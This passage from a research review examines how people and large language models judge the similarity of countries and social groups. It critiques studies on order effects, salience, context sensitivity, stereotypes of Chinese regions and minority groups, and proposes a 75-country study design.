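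Success overlaps with competence and status, so the real disagreement was about warmth. Warmth still appeared in Koch and colleagues' map, where groups near the middle seemed warmer than groups at the extremes, such as the very rich, the very poor or people with radical beliefs of either kind. The regression used to name the axes would miss a pattern like this. For example, if five groups at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have warmth ratings of 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1, position determines warmth completely, yet the correlation between them is zero because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other.

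The axes for groups resemble the ones for nations. Wish's students arranged countries by economic development and political alignment, and decades later other people arranged groups by economic success and political belief. Perhaps people sort any collection of human groups this way when nobody tells them what to look for. The "how similar" question may also favour public, widely known attributes over private feelings, in which case the method would explain part of the resemblance.

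Proponents of the two models then worked together, and their results partly support the second possibility. *Groups' Warmth Is a Personal Matter* (Koch, Imhoff, Unkelbach and colleagues, 2020), which Susan Fiske co-wrote, found that people agree less about how warm groups are than about their success and beliefs. A conservative may find churchgoers warm and activists cold, and a progressive may feel the reverse. Each could rely heavily on warmth, but their opposite judgements would largely cancel out when averaged, just as the two invented raters' views of the Soviet Union did. An averaged map shows the dimensions people share, so it can miss one that matters a great deal to each of them.

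The information people look for when judging groups also depends on their purpose. In *Relational Versus Structural Goals Prioritize Different Social Information* (2022), Nicolas, Fiske, Koch and colleagues found that people who expect to deal with members of a group look first for information about warmth, while people who want to understand how society is organised give more priority to status and beliefs. A request to compare dozens of groups is closer to the second situation. In *Navigating the Social World* (2021), Abele, Ellemers, Fiske and colleagues, who between them represented five rival theories, agreed on two basic dimensions, a vertical one for getting ahead (competence and agency) and a horizontal one for getting along (warmth and communion). They accepted conservative or progressive beliefs as a third dimension that appears in some contexts, but still disagreed about which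 dimension has priority and when.

*The ABC of Society* (Koch, Dorrough, Glöckner and Imhoff, 2020) reports that people cooperate more with groups whose socioeconomic success and beliefs they perceive as closer to their own. A map of groups usually shows only how similar the groups are to each other, so a researcher could use it to predict whom someone will cooperate with only if they also knew where that person belongs on the map.

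## Asking language models how alike countries are

Wish's study of nations would be easy to repeat with a language model, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a large version that asks a model how similar two countries are for every pair in a long list. The available results either cover 21 pairs of countries or come from related questions, such as which country comes to mind first or which of two countries has the better culture.

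A few studies come close to a full matrix. Arif and colleagues computed distances for all 2,775 pairs of 75 countries, but they used activations and never asked the models to compare countries. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt stating that two named countries are similar in how they view the morality of some topic, but the results they report concern moral ratings of one country at a time.

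*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) contains a table, with a row and a column for each nationality, of a model's predictions of how intensely people of one nationality empathise with people of another. A two-dimensional plot of the rows put English-speaking countries near Protestant and Catholic Europe and usually far from Latin America and the African-Islamic countries. Recognisable regions can therefore appear in a model's answers about pairs of nationalities. However, two countries are close together in this plot if the model expects their people to feel alike about everyone else, which is different from the countries themselves being similar.

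### Evidence from other domains

When researchers have collected similarity ratings from language models in bulk, the ratings have recovered known structure. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate pairs of sensory stimuli from written descriptions, such as a tone's frequency or the code for a colour on a web page. They averaged ten ratings per pair. The best model's averages correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour, but at only 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre.

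The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. When the researchers split the human raters into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.63 for consonants and 0.95 for pitch. A study of countries would also need to measure how well its human raters agree, because otherwise nobody could tell a poor model from noisy human data.

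Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether the models were just looking up stored facts. The human ratings of pitch and consonants were new, so no model could have seen them in training. When the team shifted the tones by a tenth of a semitone, so that the frequencies no longer matched any note in a standard table, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.95, slightly higher than before. When they replaced each colour code with words that people associate with the colour, the correlation fell to 0.53. The colour-word result is relevant to countries because a model reading a country's name has only such associations to use.

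Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects instead of using rating scales. Each choice implies that the other two objects are the most similar pair. GPT-3.5 worked from written descriptions and Gemini Pro Vision from photographs. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and each model judged 4.7 million of them, or 0.44%. The team then scored every object on 66 dimensions, adjusting the scores to predict the choices as well as possible.

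To check the result, the researchers collected choices for every triplet among 48 objects and did not use them in the fitting. The predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.71 for GPT-3.5, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people. Many dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as animals, food or vehicles, but a few that people used, such as redness and tubular shape, did not appear in the models' data. Seventy-five countries form only 67,525 triplets, so a researcher could ask a model about all of them. Each pair of countries would appear in 73 triplets, and its similarity would be the share of those in which the model picked the third country as the odd one out.

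The rock ratings collected by Sanders and colleagues passed a harder test, which was to predict behaviour in a task that didn't involve rating. Other people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten geological categories. The researchers used a standard theory of categorisation, in which people tend to put an item into the category whose known members are nearest to it on the map. The theory explained 83.5% of the variation in how people sorted the rocks when the map was made from people's similarity ratings, and 89.5% when it was made from GPT-4o's, probably because the sparse human ratings were very noisy. GPT-4o's advantage shrank to less than one percentage point when the theory also used five additional rated properties of the rocks. Maps from two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse than the human map throughout.

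*Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (2026) reports GPT-4o-mini's similarity values for 12,720 pairs of smells, more than four times the number of pairs among 75 countries, so cost does not explain why nobody has done this for countries. But people largely agree about colours, smells and rocks and much less about countries, and companies train their models to be careful about countries, so success with rocks is only moderately encouraging.

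### Tversky and Gati's country pairs

*Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains the only direct similarity ratings of countries by language models. The study gave eight models (Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) the 21 pairs of countries that people in Tversky and Gati's research had rated as slightly more similar when the less prominent country came first. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the results are best read as a record of earlier models.

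The scale ran from 0 (no similarity) to 20 (complete similarity). The researchers used four temperatures (0.001, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5) and three wordings:

- "assess the degree to which" A is similar to B
- "is A similar to B?"
- "how similar are A and B?"

Eight models, four temperatures and three wordings make 96 settings. In each setting, the model rated all 21 country pairs in both orders, in separate prompts. A one-sided t-test at the 0.05 level checked whether ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

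Uprety and colleagues also put both orders into a single prompt, so that the model answered the two questions together. They assumed that a person who saw both questions side by side would give the same number twice, though they did not test this on people. They counted a setting as human-like if the order made a significant difference in separate prompts but not in the joint one. Their text says that nine settings met both conditions, but their table lists eight:

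| Model | Temperature | Wording | p, separate prompts | Both orders in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | how similar are | 0.024 | p = 0.859 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.5 | how similar are | 0.046 | p = 0.391 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | is A similar to B | 0.022 | identical scores |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | is A similar to B | 0.018 | identical scores |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | assess the degree | 0.036 | p = 0.773 |
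| Llama 2 13B | 1.5 | assess the degree | 0.034 | p = 0.848 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | how similar are | 0.017 | p = 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | assess the degree | 0.035 | identical scores |

The paper concludes that GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B match human judgements at these settings. This is too generous. If order made no difference to any model, 96 tests at the 0.05 level would still produce about five positives (96 × 0.05 = 4.8). With independent tests, eight or more would turn up about 11% of the time and nine or more about 5% of the time. These tests are not independent, since they share models and country pairs, and that makes a high count by luck more likely. (Settings that showed an asymmetry in separate prompts but failed the joint check are missing from the table, so the number of significant asymmetries may be somewhat higher.)

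The pattern of the positives also looks like chance. No p-value is below 0.017, whereas a real effect across many settings should produce some very small ones. No model has more than two positives in its twelve settings, and GPT-4 has one, at a single temperature and wording. The results for the different wordings don't fit Tversky's theory either. "How similar are A and B?" makes neither country the subject, so it should produce little or no asymmetry. But it produces positives at about the same rate as the other two wordings, three in 32 settings compared with five in 64. If being named first is enough to make a country the subject, the theory makes no prediction about wording.

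However, the study does not show that the models' ratings were symmetric. Most settings had no significant asymmetry, but 21 pairs are too few to detect a small one. To be significant, the average difference between the two orders must be at least 0.38 times the standard deviation of the 21 differences. If that standard deviation was 2 points, the average had to reach 0.75 points. The human asymmetry was only 0.42 points, so a model with the same asymmetry could have failed the test in most settings.

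The effect may also be undesirable. Uprety and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant, which should give the same answer when comparing two phones, whichever one the customer names first.

### How often a country comes to mind, and how favourably

Testing for asymmetry requires knowing which country in each pair is more salient, and the 21 pairs rely on judgements made by people in Israel in the 1970s. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, measured something close to salience in language models. They told five models to adopt a national identity, such as that of an American, and then asked which nation a given adjective brought to mind. They used 193 nationalities and 516 adjectives, 316 positive and 200 negative.

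They report two numbers. One is the share of all answers that name a given country or region, which measures how readily it comes to mind. The other is the share of those answers that were replies to a positive adjective, which measures how favourably the model treats it. To make the numbers comparable, they reduced the positive adjectives to 200 and gave each region's nationalities equal weight. These are the results for two of the models, using the United Nations' regional groups:

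| Region named | GPT-4o: share of answers | GPT-4o: positive | Gemma 2: share of answers | Gemma 2: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 41.6% | 63.2% | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Asia-Pacific | 18.4% | 55.3% | 14.7% | 54.4% |
| Eastern Europe | 9.2% | 43.8% | 11.3% | 33.0% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 7.6% | 53.0% | 9.0% | 49.7% |
| Africa | 8.0% | 53.1% | 9.4% | 52.0% |

The "others" in the first row include the United States, Canada and Australia. Gemma 2 named countries in this Western group more than five times as often as African countries, but almost equally favourably. It named Eastern European countries slightly more often than African ones, but much less favourably. Eastern Europe had the lowest positive share in all five models. In some cases, groups named less often were also named less favourably. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B named African countries in only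 7% to 8% of their answers, and 36% to 38% of those answers were replies to positive adjectives, compared with about 61% for the Western group.

The United States shows most clearly why frequency and approval need to be measured separately. It was the most common answer overall, at 16%. When the models took on Latin American identities, it made up about a third of their answers, but they treated it particularly negatively.

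Refusals distort the measure of favour. GPT-4o declined to answer 6.6% of the time, almost always when the adjective was negative, and another 7.9% of its answers were unusable, again mostly for negative adjectives. As a result, when it did name a country, the adjective was positive about 57% of the time, so the neutral point for this model is 57% rather than 50%. Africa's 53% is therefore slightly below average, even though it is above 50%.

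Salience also depends heavily on the assigned identity. When the models played simply "a person", the 20 most common answers were all from the Western or Asia-Pacific groups. Assigning a nationality raised the share of answers naming the matching country by 17 percentage points on average, and the share naming that country's region by about 35 points. A prompt that reveals where the user comes from may shift which countries the model treats as prominent.

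A low positive share does not necessarily mean hostility. Kamruzzaman and Kim compared models answering as Americans with a Gallup survey of Americans, in which 59% viewed Mexico favourably. When the models were asked the survey's own question, all of their answers about Mexico were favourable. In the adjective task, only 7% of the answers naming Mexico responded to positive adjectives. The models probably associated most positive adjectives more strongly with other countries, which is weak evidence of how they would rate Mexico alone. Across ten countries, the adjective task matched the Gallup ranking more closely (a rank correlation of 0.85) than the survey question did (0.73), although the adjective task's percentages were further from Gallup's.

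### Whether comparisons hold up when the task changes

A map of countries is only worth making if the model's comparisons stay much the same from one prompt to the next. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study of pairwise questions from political science, repeated 493 identical requests and got the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Reversing the order of the two options changed the winner more often, in 8.5% to 8.8% of cases. The model favoured the second option in one set of questions but showed almost no order bias in another, so a fixed correction would not work. The safest remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, although using one order made little difference in this study, where scores computed from each order separately correlated at 0.98.

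The purpose of the request matters more. Kerche and colleagues had asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions comparing pairs of places and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a ranking holds when the model compares countries as part of another task. The study used 15 countries and six traits. Four were matters of taste: better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have measurable answers.

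Each question appeared in five contexts. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and the fifth contained only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. With 105 pairs, two orders and 20 repetitions, this came to 126,000 questions for each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4.

The team then tested, for every model and trait, whether each pair of contexts led to different choices. Of these 300 tests, 37% (about 111) were significant, compared with the 15 expected by chance. This is far stronger evidence of an effect than eight or nine out of 96. For Llama-3.3-70B, the team also varied the wording and the temperature. Context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and temperature in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce. A study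 that checks only paraphrases and temperatures, as many do, can therefore miss the largest source of variation.

With this many repetitions, even small shifts would be statistically significant, so the gap between the average ranks of Northern and Southern countries is a better measure of their size. Across contexts, this gap moved by 1.9 places out of 15 on the matters of taste and by 0.4 places on the measurable traits. Every model leaned further towards the North than its own average when asked the bare question, and further towards the South when writing a video script. The bare question therefore cannot serve as a neutral baseline.

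Trhlik and colleagues also grouped countries by the pattern of the models' preferences, which is the closest they come to a map. The groups changed from one context to the next and did not reliably follow language, region or political alignment. One group included both Switzerland and Nigeria. But these are preferences on single traits, and two countries can have equally good "vibes" without being alike. Judgements of overall similarity draw on many features at once, which might make them more stable across contexts. They might also be less stable, because the question doesn't specify which features to compare. A travel article could lead a model to focus on food and beaches, and a trade briefing could lead it to focus on tariffs and ports. Nobody appears to have tested whether similarity judgements are more or less stable than single-trait preferences.

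In a second task, the same models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, such as sums of money or lives saved in seven world regions. Together the two tasks produced over 1.2 million decisions. The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings within the human-life category were much less stable, and for the Qwen model they correlated at only 0.42 between two contexts. Similarly, on a map of countries, neighbours within a bloc could change positions while the broad blocs stay in place, and a single correlation between two whole matrices would hide those changes.

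### A design for 75 countries

The 75 countries used by Arif and colleagues are a sensible choice because a map built from similarity judgements could be compared with an existing map of how a model represents those countries internally. In the basic version, the model would rate how alike two countries are from 1 to 9, with each of the 2,775 pairs in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The prompt should not include example ratings of countries, since these would suggest which features to weigh. Where a company provides token probabilities, the average rating weighted by those probabilities is better than the single most likely rating, because rounding to a whole number can hide a small asymmetry.

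Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of requests to 5,550. Using three wordings raises it to 16,650, and running each request ten times raises it to 166,500 per model. This is feasible, since Trhlik and colleagues asked each of their models about 248,500 questions. A random subset of 300 pairs could also be presented in four contexts, such as a travel article and a trade briefing, which would add 24,000 requests with both orders and ten runs. Another version of the prompt could list all 75 countries, since people's ratings depend on which other countries they have in mind.

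The average of the two orders goes into the similarity matrix. The difference between them is useful too. Let D_ij be the rating with country i as the subject minus the rating with country j as the subject. If every asymmetry comes from one prominence score per country, the best estimate of country j's score is

g_j = (1/n) Σ_i D_ij

where n is the number of countries, and D_ij should be close to g_j − g_i for every pair. In the earlier example of Luxembourg, Belgium and France, with asymmetries of 1, 2 and 3, the scores are −4/3 for Luxembourg, −1/3 for Belgium and 5/3 for France, and their differences reproduce all three asymmetries. With 75 countries, 75 scores have to account for 2,775 asymmetries, which is a demanding test. The researcher could then see whether the scores match how often the model names each country in a task like Kamruzzaman and Kim's. It would be wise to choose one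 main analysis per model in advance, so that the results do not have to be picked out of 96 tests.

Researchers should record refusals separately. If a model mainly refuses to compare countries that are enemies, the missing entries in the matrix are not random, and filling them with averages would distort the map.

Finally, the study needs an estimate of reliability. The usual method splits the ratings into two halves, builds a matrix from each and correlates the two. Since each half has only half the data, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full set:

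reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.80 between the halves gives an estimated reliability of 0.89 for the full set. This estimate depends heavily on how the runs are split. If both halves use the same prompt at a low temperature, they will agree almost perfectly, but this only shows that the model's output is repeatable. The figure to report is the one from halves with different wordings or contexts, because it shows how much of the map stays the same when the prompt changes.

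Reliability also limits how well the judged map can match anything else. If two matrices have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the highest correlation we can expect between them is √(r₁r₂), even if the structures behind them are identical. If the reliability is 0.80 for the judgements and 0.95 for the activations, the limit is 0.87, so a correlation of 0.70 between them would understate how closely the underlying structures match.

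## Asking language models to judge social groups

A researcher could apply the similarity-judgement design used for 75 countries to social groups such as the elderly, bankers or Muslims. Most studies of how language models represent groups have instead had the models rate each group on dimensions fixed in advance, warmth and competence, which come from the stereotype content model. Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) did this early on with a framework called StereoMap, and later studies have adapted its prompts.

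Fixed scales require few judgements and are easy to interpret. Forty groups need 40 ratings per trait, compared with 780 similarity judgements to cover every pair, and the axes already have names. But such ratings cannot reveal a dimension that nobody asked about. Suppose two groups both score 3 for warmth and 4 for competence, but one is conservative and the other progressive. Any plot of these ratings would put them at the same point unless the researcher had thought to add a scale for beliefs. The scales also can't show that warmth is important to how the model represents groups, because a model that is asked for a warmth rating will usually give one.

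Unguided similarity ratings avoid both problems. In *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues give the example of doctors and bankers, who seem alike to someone thinking about competence but different to someone thinking about warmth. Their participants also supply the list of groups by naming the ones that make up their society.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that collects such similarity ratings of groups from a language model. So it is unknown whether a model's map of groups would have axes for socioeconomic success and for conservative or progressive beliefs, as people's maps do.

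The nearest substitute is to have the model list the traits. Nicolas and Caliskan (2025), in *What Are Chatbots’ Stereotypes About?*, had four models describe 87 social categories and found 14 dimensions in the answers, including health, family and appearance. An earlier version, *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024), requested 50 characteristics per category. Warmth and competence together covered about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3, while the full set of dimensions covered 88% to 94%. Fixed scales for warmth and competence alone would therefore have missed between a third and a half of the answers.

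Asking for lists of traits also lets researchers measure how often a dimension comes up separately from whether a group is described as high or low on it. Americans rate nurses and doctors as about equally warm and competent, but when describing them freely, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. Across the dimensions, how often the models mentioned each one correlated with how often people did at 0.94 to 0.96, but whether they described groups as high or low on it correlated with people's descriptions at only 0.56 to 0.60. Both figures are averages over all the categories, so they don't show whether a model describes any particular group as people do.

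### Thirty-four regions of China

Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, used fixed scales to study how models rate the residents of China's 34 provincial-level regions. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for their "default impression" of each region's residents on eight traits, scored from 1 to 5. Four traits made up warmth (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four made up competence (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition).

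The models largely agreed on how to rank the regions. Rank correlations between pairs of models averaged 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth. English and Chinese prompts produced much the same rankings, with correlations of at least 0.75 for every model, even though GLM-5.2's competence ratings dropped by an average of 0.74 points.

In all six models, regions with higher competence ratings tended to have lower warmth ratings. The correlation ranged from −0.56 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, the only model for which it was not statistically significant. Abele and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in people, who, when comparing two groups, tend to see the more powerful one as more competent than warm and the other as more warm than competent.

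Because of the trade-off, a plot of warmth against competence contains less information than a plot of two unrelated scales. If two sets of ranks correlate at −0.56, a single line from "warm but less competent" to "competent but colder" captures (1 + 0.56)/2, or 78%, of their variation. For GPT-5.4 the figure is 58%, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scales. A region's position on the line is probably closely related to its wealth, since economic output correlated with competence ratings at 0.81 on average and with warmth ratings at −0.33.

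Di and colleagues also had the models choose between two people who differed only in their home region. Nine tasks covered education, work and social life, with three tasks on each, and the models compared all 561 pairs of regions in both orders. Each region's score was the share of comparisons it won. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another won none.

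A forced choice records which option a model prefers but not by how much, so this result could reflect a slight but steady preference for some regions rather than extreme bias. If a model ranked the 34 regions with perfect consistency, their scores would be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Claude Sonnet 5's scores had exactly that standard deviation in all three education tasks, yet its trait ratings varied the least of the six models. GLM-5.2 had the most varied ratings and the least varied choices. Forced choices and trait ratings would therefore rank the models very differently for bias.

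Rated warmth also did not explain the choices about romance, cooperation and trust. The models tended to choose people from richer regions (the average correlation with income was 0.72), although they rated them as slightly less warm (−0.31). Each model's two correlations with income imply that its warmth ratings and social choices could not have correlated above about 0.5. The models may have judged people by success even where one would expect warmth to matter most.

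### The same order at a more positive level

Di and colleagues had no human ratings of the regions, so their results show that the models agree with each other but not whether they agree with people. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, compared models with people on seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexuals and heterosexuals. They surveyed 97 people and, in August 2024, three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 7B). The people and models rated how society views each group, not their own opinion of it.

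The models ranked the groups in mostly the same order as people did, with a strong correlation for competence and a moderate one for warmth. Women ranked highest for warmth and men for competence. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reproduced the human pattern closely, but in Gemini's ratings the order for warmth was nearly the reverse of the order for competence. With only seven groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the moderate correlation for warmth is weak evidence of agreement with people.

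The models' ratings were also more positive. People's average ratings ranged from about 2 to 4 on the five-point scale, and the models' from about 3 to 4. Even compression doesn't distort a map, because ratings of 2, 3 and 4 become 3, 3.5 and 4, which keeps their order and relative spacing. But if a model mainly raises the ratings of groups that people view negatively, 2, 3 and 4 might become 3, 3.1 and 4. The rank correlation with people would still be perfect, but the two lower groups would now be close together on the map.

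Chat training may partly explain the positive ratings. Nicolas and Caliskan found that the characteristics listed by ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral were positive on average, while those from a version of Llama 3 without chat training were neutral. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A model can also rank groups in the same order as people do but describe them differently. When Ostrow and Lopez asked for keywords about nonbinary people, human participants most often gave "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT-3.5 most often gave "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". However, nonbinary characters in the stories the models wrote often faced misunderstanding and hardship.

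### Telling groups apart by their associations

A model can answer as a member of each group instead of rating groups from outside, and a researcher can build a map from the differences between the answers. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) tested how well such answers reflect real groups. The researchers used four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks because these have no agreed meaning that a model could have learned. The response to each picture consisted of three objects, three concepts and a feeling.

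Three hundred people gave their own associations and then reported which groups they belonged to. For each of five pairs of groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, another 300 people predicted what members of both groups would say. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B did both tasks. When the models gave associations as a group member, prompts assigned them an identity, such as "You are a Republican". The researchers ran each prompt 80 times across four temperatures.

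A classifier then saw one set of seven associations and had to say which of the two groups it came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The same two models served as classifiers. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the percentage GPT-4o mini got right and the second is Llama's:

| Source of the associations | Republican or Democrat | Man or woman | Extrovert or introvert | City or country person | Morning or night person |
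|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, for themselves | 49.3 / 46.0 | 53.8 / 48.9 | 60.0 / 54.9 | 50.8 / 49.0 | 51.9 / 50.8 |
| People, predicting groups | 65.0 / 57.4 | 74.8 / 63.8 | 77.1 / 79.0 | 74.9 / 67.0 | 78.2 / 71.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, as a member | 50.5 / 54.0 | 50.9 / 50.7 | 77.3 / 82.8 | 55.6 / 52.7 | 64.7 / 59.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, predicting groups | 90.4 / 83.8 | 84.9 / 71.0 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 95.4 / 94.4 | 97.0 / 79.9 |
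| Llama, as a member | 64.0 / 58.3 | 59.9 / 55.6 | 80.9 / 83.6 | 72.9 / 69.2 | 65.0 / 60.2 |
| Llama, predicting groups | 79.3 / 71.5 | 90.4 / 79.5 | 97.2 / 95.6 | 95.0 / 94.3 | 85.7 / 80.1 |

Classifiers could barely tell which group people belonged to from their own associations. They distinguished groups better using people's predictions of others' associations, and better still using the models' predictions, reaching 99.9% accuracy for GPT-4o mini's predictions about extroverts and introverts. When the models answered as group members, accuracy was much lower, but still about 70% or higher for personality and, with Llama, for city and country people.

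Zhao and colleagues say that people exaggerate stereotypes by enlarging weak tendencies in real answers, while models hallucinate them. They conclude this because the models' predictions used different kinds of words from both people's answers and the models' own answers as group members. The table supports the claim that models separate groups too sharply, but it doesn't show where the content of the predictions came from. The researchers rely mainly on plots of word meanings to show that.

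The design has some weaknesses. The classifiers had no training on these answers, so they could use only the differences they already associated with each group. They could therefore miss a real difference between Republicans and Democrats that fits no familiar stereotype, which makes the near-chance results for people less conclusive than the high scores for models. The researchers also falsely told the people making predictions that research had found significant differences between the groups. The models received the same prompts, so this may have inflated both sets of predictions, but it doesn't readily explain why the models' predictions were so much easier to separate. Both models are also small and old.

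The researchers also tested whether more information about individuals would help. They showed GPT-4o mini a participant's real answers to three pictures and had it predict that person's answer to a fourth. (The abstract calls this fine-tuning, but only the prompt changed.) The predictions still varied less than people's answers, but they were almost as similar between groups as within them, so they did not exaggerate group differences in this test.

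### What exaggerated separation does to a map

A rough calculation converts the classifier's accuracy into distance on a map. Suppose that each group's answers scatter around a centre in a bell-shaped pattern, with the same spread for both groups. The best possible accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where d is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With GPT-4o mini as the classifier, average accuracy over the five pairs was 53.2% for people's own answers, 74.0% for people's predictions and 93.5% for GPT-4o mini's predictions. These figures correspond to distances of about 0.2, 1.3 and 3.0. A map built from the model's predictions would therefore put opposing groups more than twice as far apart as a map built from people's predictions, and many times further apart than their actual answers.

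GPT-4o mini stretches some distances between groups more than others, which changes the shape of the map. People's predictions put extroverts and introverts about 1.5 apart and men and women about 1.3 apart. In GPT-4o mini's predictions, the distances are about 6.2 and 2.1. On a map of all ten groups, the main dimension could reflect personality simply because the model's stereotype of it is very sharp. A split-half reliability check would not reveal the problem, because the model would repeat the stereotype in every run.

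Language models may also represent some groups as more varied than others. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, a 2024 study of ChatGPT, found that the model described African, Asian and Hispanic Americans each as more homogeneous than White Americans. If a map measures distance relative to the spread within groups, it would place these minorities further from each other than from White Americans, even if the centres of all four groups were equally far apart.

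Direct similarity ratings don't require the model to speak for a group, so they may not have this fault, but nobody seems to have checked. The results cast doubt on one way of extending Koch's method to models. Average human ratings can hide warmth because people disagree about which groups are warm, so a researcher might have a model rate the groups while playing many different people, then look for warmth in the differences between their ratings. Those differences could easily come from the model's stereotypes of the people it is playing.

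### What group labels hide

Unlike Chinese regions, most social groups overlap. Gay men are men, as Ostrow and Lopez point out, and a nonbinary person may also be bisexual. A model may therefore rate "gay men" and "men" as similar because one group contains the other, not because the model represents them as alike. Near-synonyms cause a related problem. The groups that Americans named most often in Koch and colleagues' research include gays, lesbians and homosexuals, as well as the poor, the working class and the lower class. Labels for nearly the same people form a tight cluster and can pull a dimension of the map towards whatever distinguishes them from other groups.

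A label can also bring different people to mind in different languages. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the model added. Models produced more harmful associations about Christians in languages where Christians are the majority. The researchers suggest that in English, for example, the label brings to mind a working-class Latin American immigrant. Roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. The regional ratings were much more stable between Chinese and English, perhaps because a place name refers to the same place in both. If so, maps of countries may also be more stable across languages.

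It is also often unclear whose view the model gives. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), telling models to answer as an insider changed their ratings of speakers' social class, but telling them to answer as an outsider had barely any effect.

Groups also differ in how familiar they are. When Koch and colleagues asked Americans which groups make up their society, 50% named Black people but only about 10% named Jews or goths. A model that has read little about a group may rate it as moderately similar to everything, which puts it near the centre of the map. In the human maps, groups near the centre seemed warm, so an obscure group could look well liked. Di and colleagues used the number of broadband users as a rough measure of a region's visibility online, which correlated with rated competence at 0.61. But large, productive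 regions have more broadband users, so this correlation cannot separate familiarity from wealth.

Refusals can skew results for groups, as they did for countries. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, had seven models fill in blanks by matching groups to descriptions. When the groups were races, the models refused 13.6% of the negative descriptions and 3.4% of the positive ones. For castes, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. Refusals at these rates have a small effect on averages. If half the descriptions of a race were negative, 52.8% of the answered ones would be positive. Gemini had a much higher refusal rate in Ostrow and Lopez's pilot, about a third of prompts, so they turned off its safety settings. They also had the models rate only positive traits, because the models often refused negative ones. Their ratings therefore don't measure negative views directly,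 since a low score for "friendly" does not mean that the model considers a group hostile.

Flattened ratings are harder to notice than refusals. A model that gives a safe, middling score to every pair containing a sensitive group leaves no gaps in the similarity matrix, but its scores provide little information about that group. Forced choices may offer a check, because Claude Sonnet 5's trait ratings for the Chinese regions varied little while its forced choices followed a nearly strict order. The odd-one-out task is the equivalent forced choice for similarity. It may reveal an order that the ratings hide, though it can also make tiny differences look large.

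## Comparing judged similarity with the model's internal activations

Psychologists who build a map from someone's similarity judgements assume that the judgements reflect how that person's mind organises the items. This assumption is hard to test in people because brain recordings give only a partial view. With a language model whose weights are public, researchers can test it by collecting the model's judgements, recording its activations for the same items and comparing the two with representational similarity analysis (RSA).

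As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared a model's similarity judgements with its internal activations for countries or social groups. One large study has both kinds of data for common nouns, and another has them for numbers. For countries, the only data are Arif and colleagues' activations.

### Forced choice and free association

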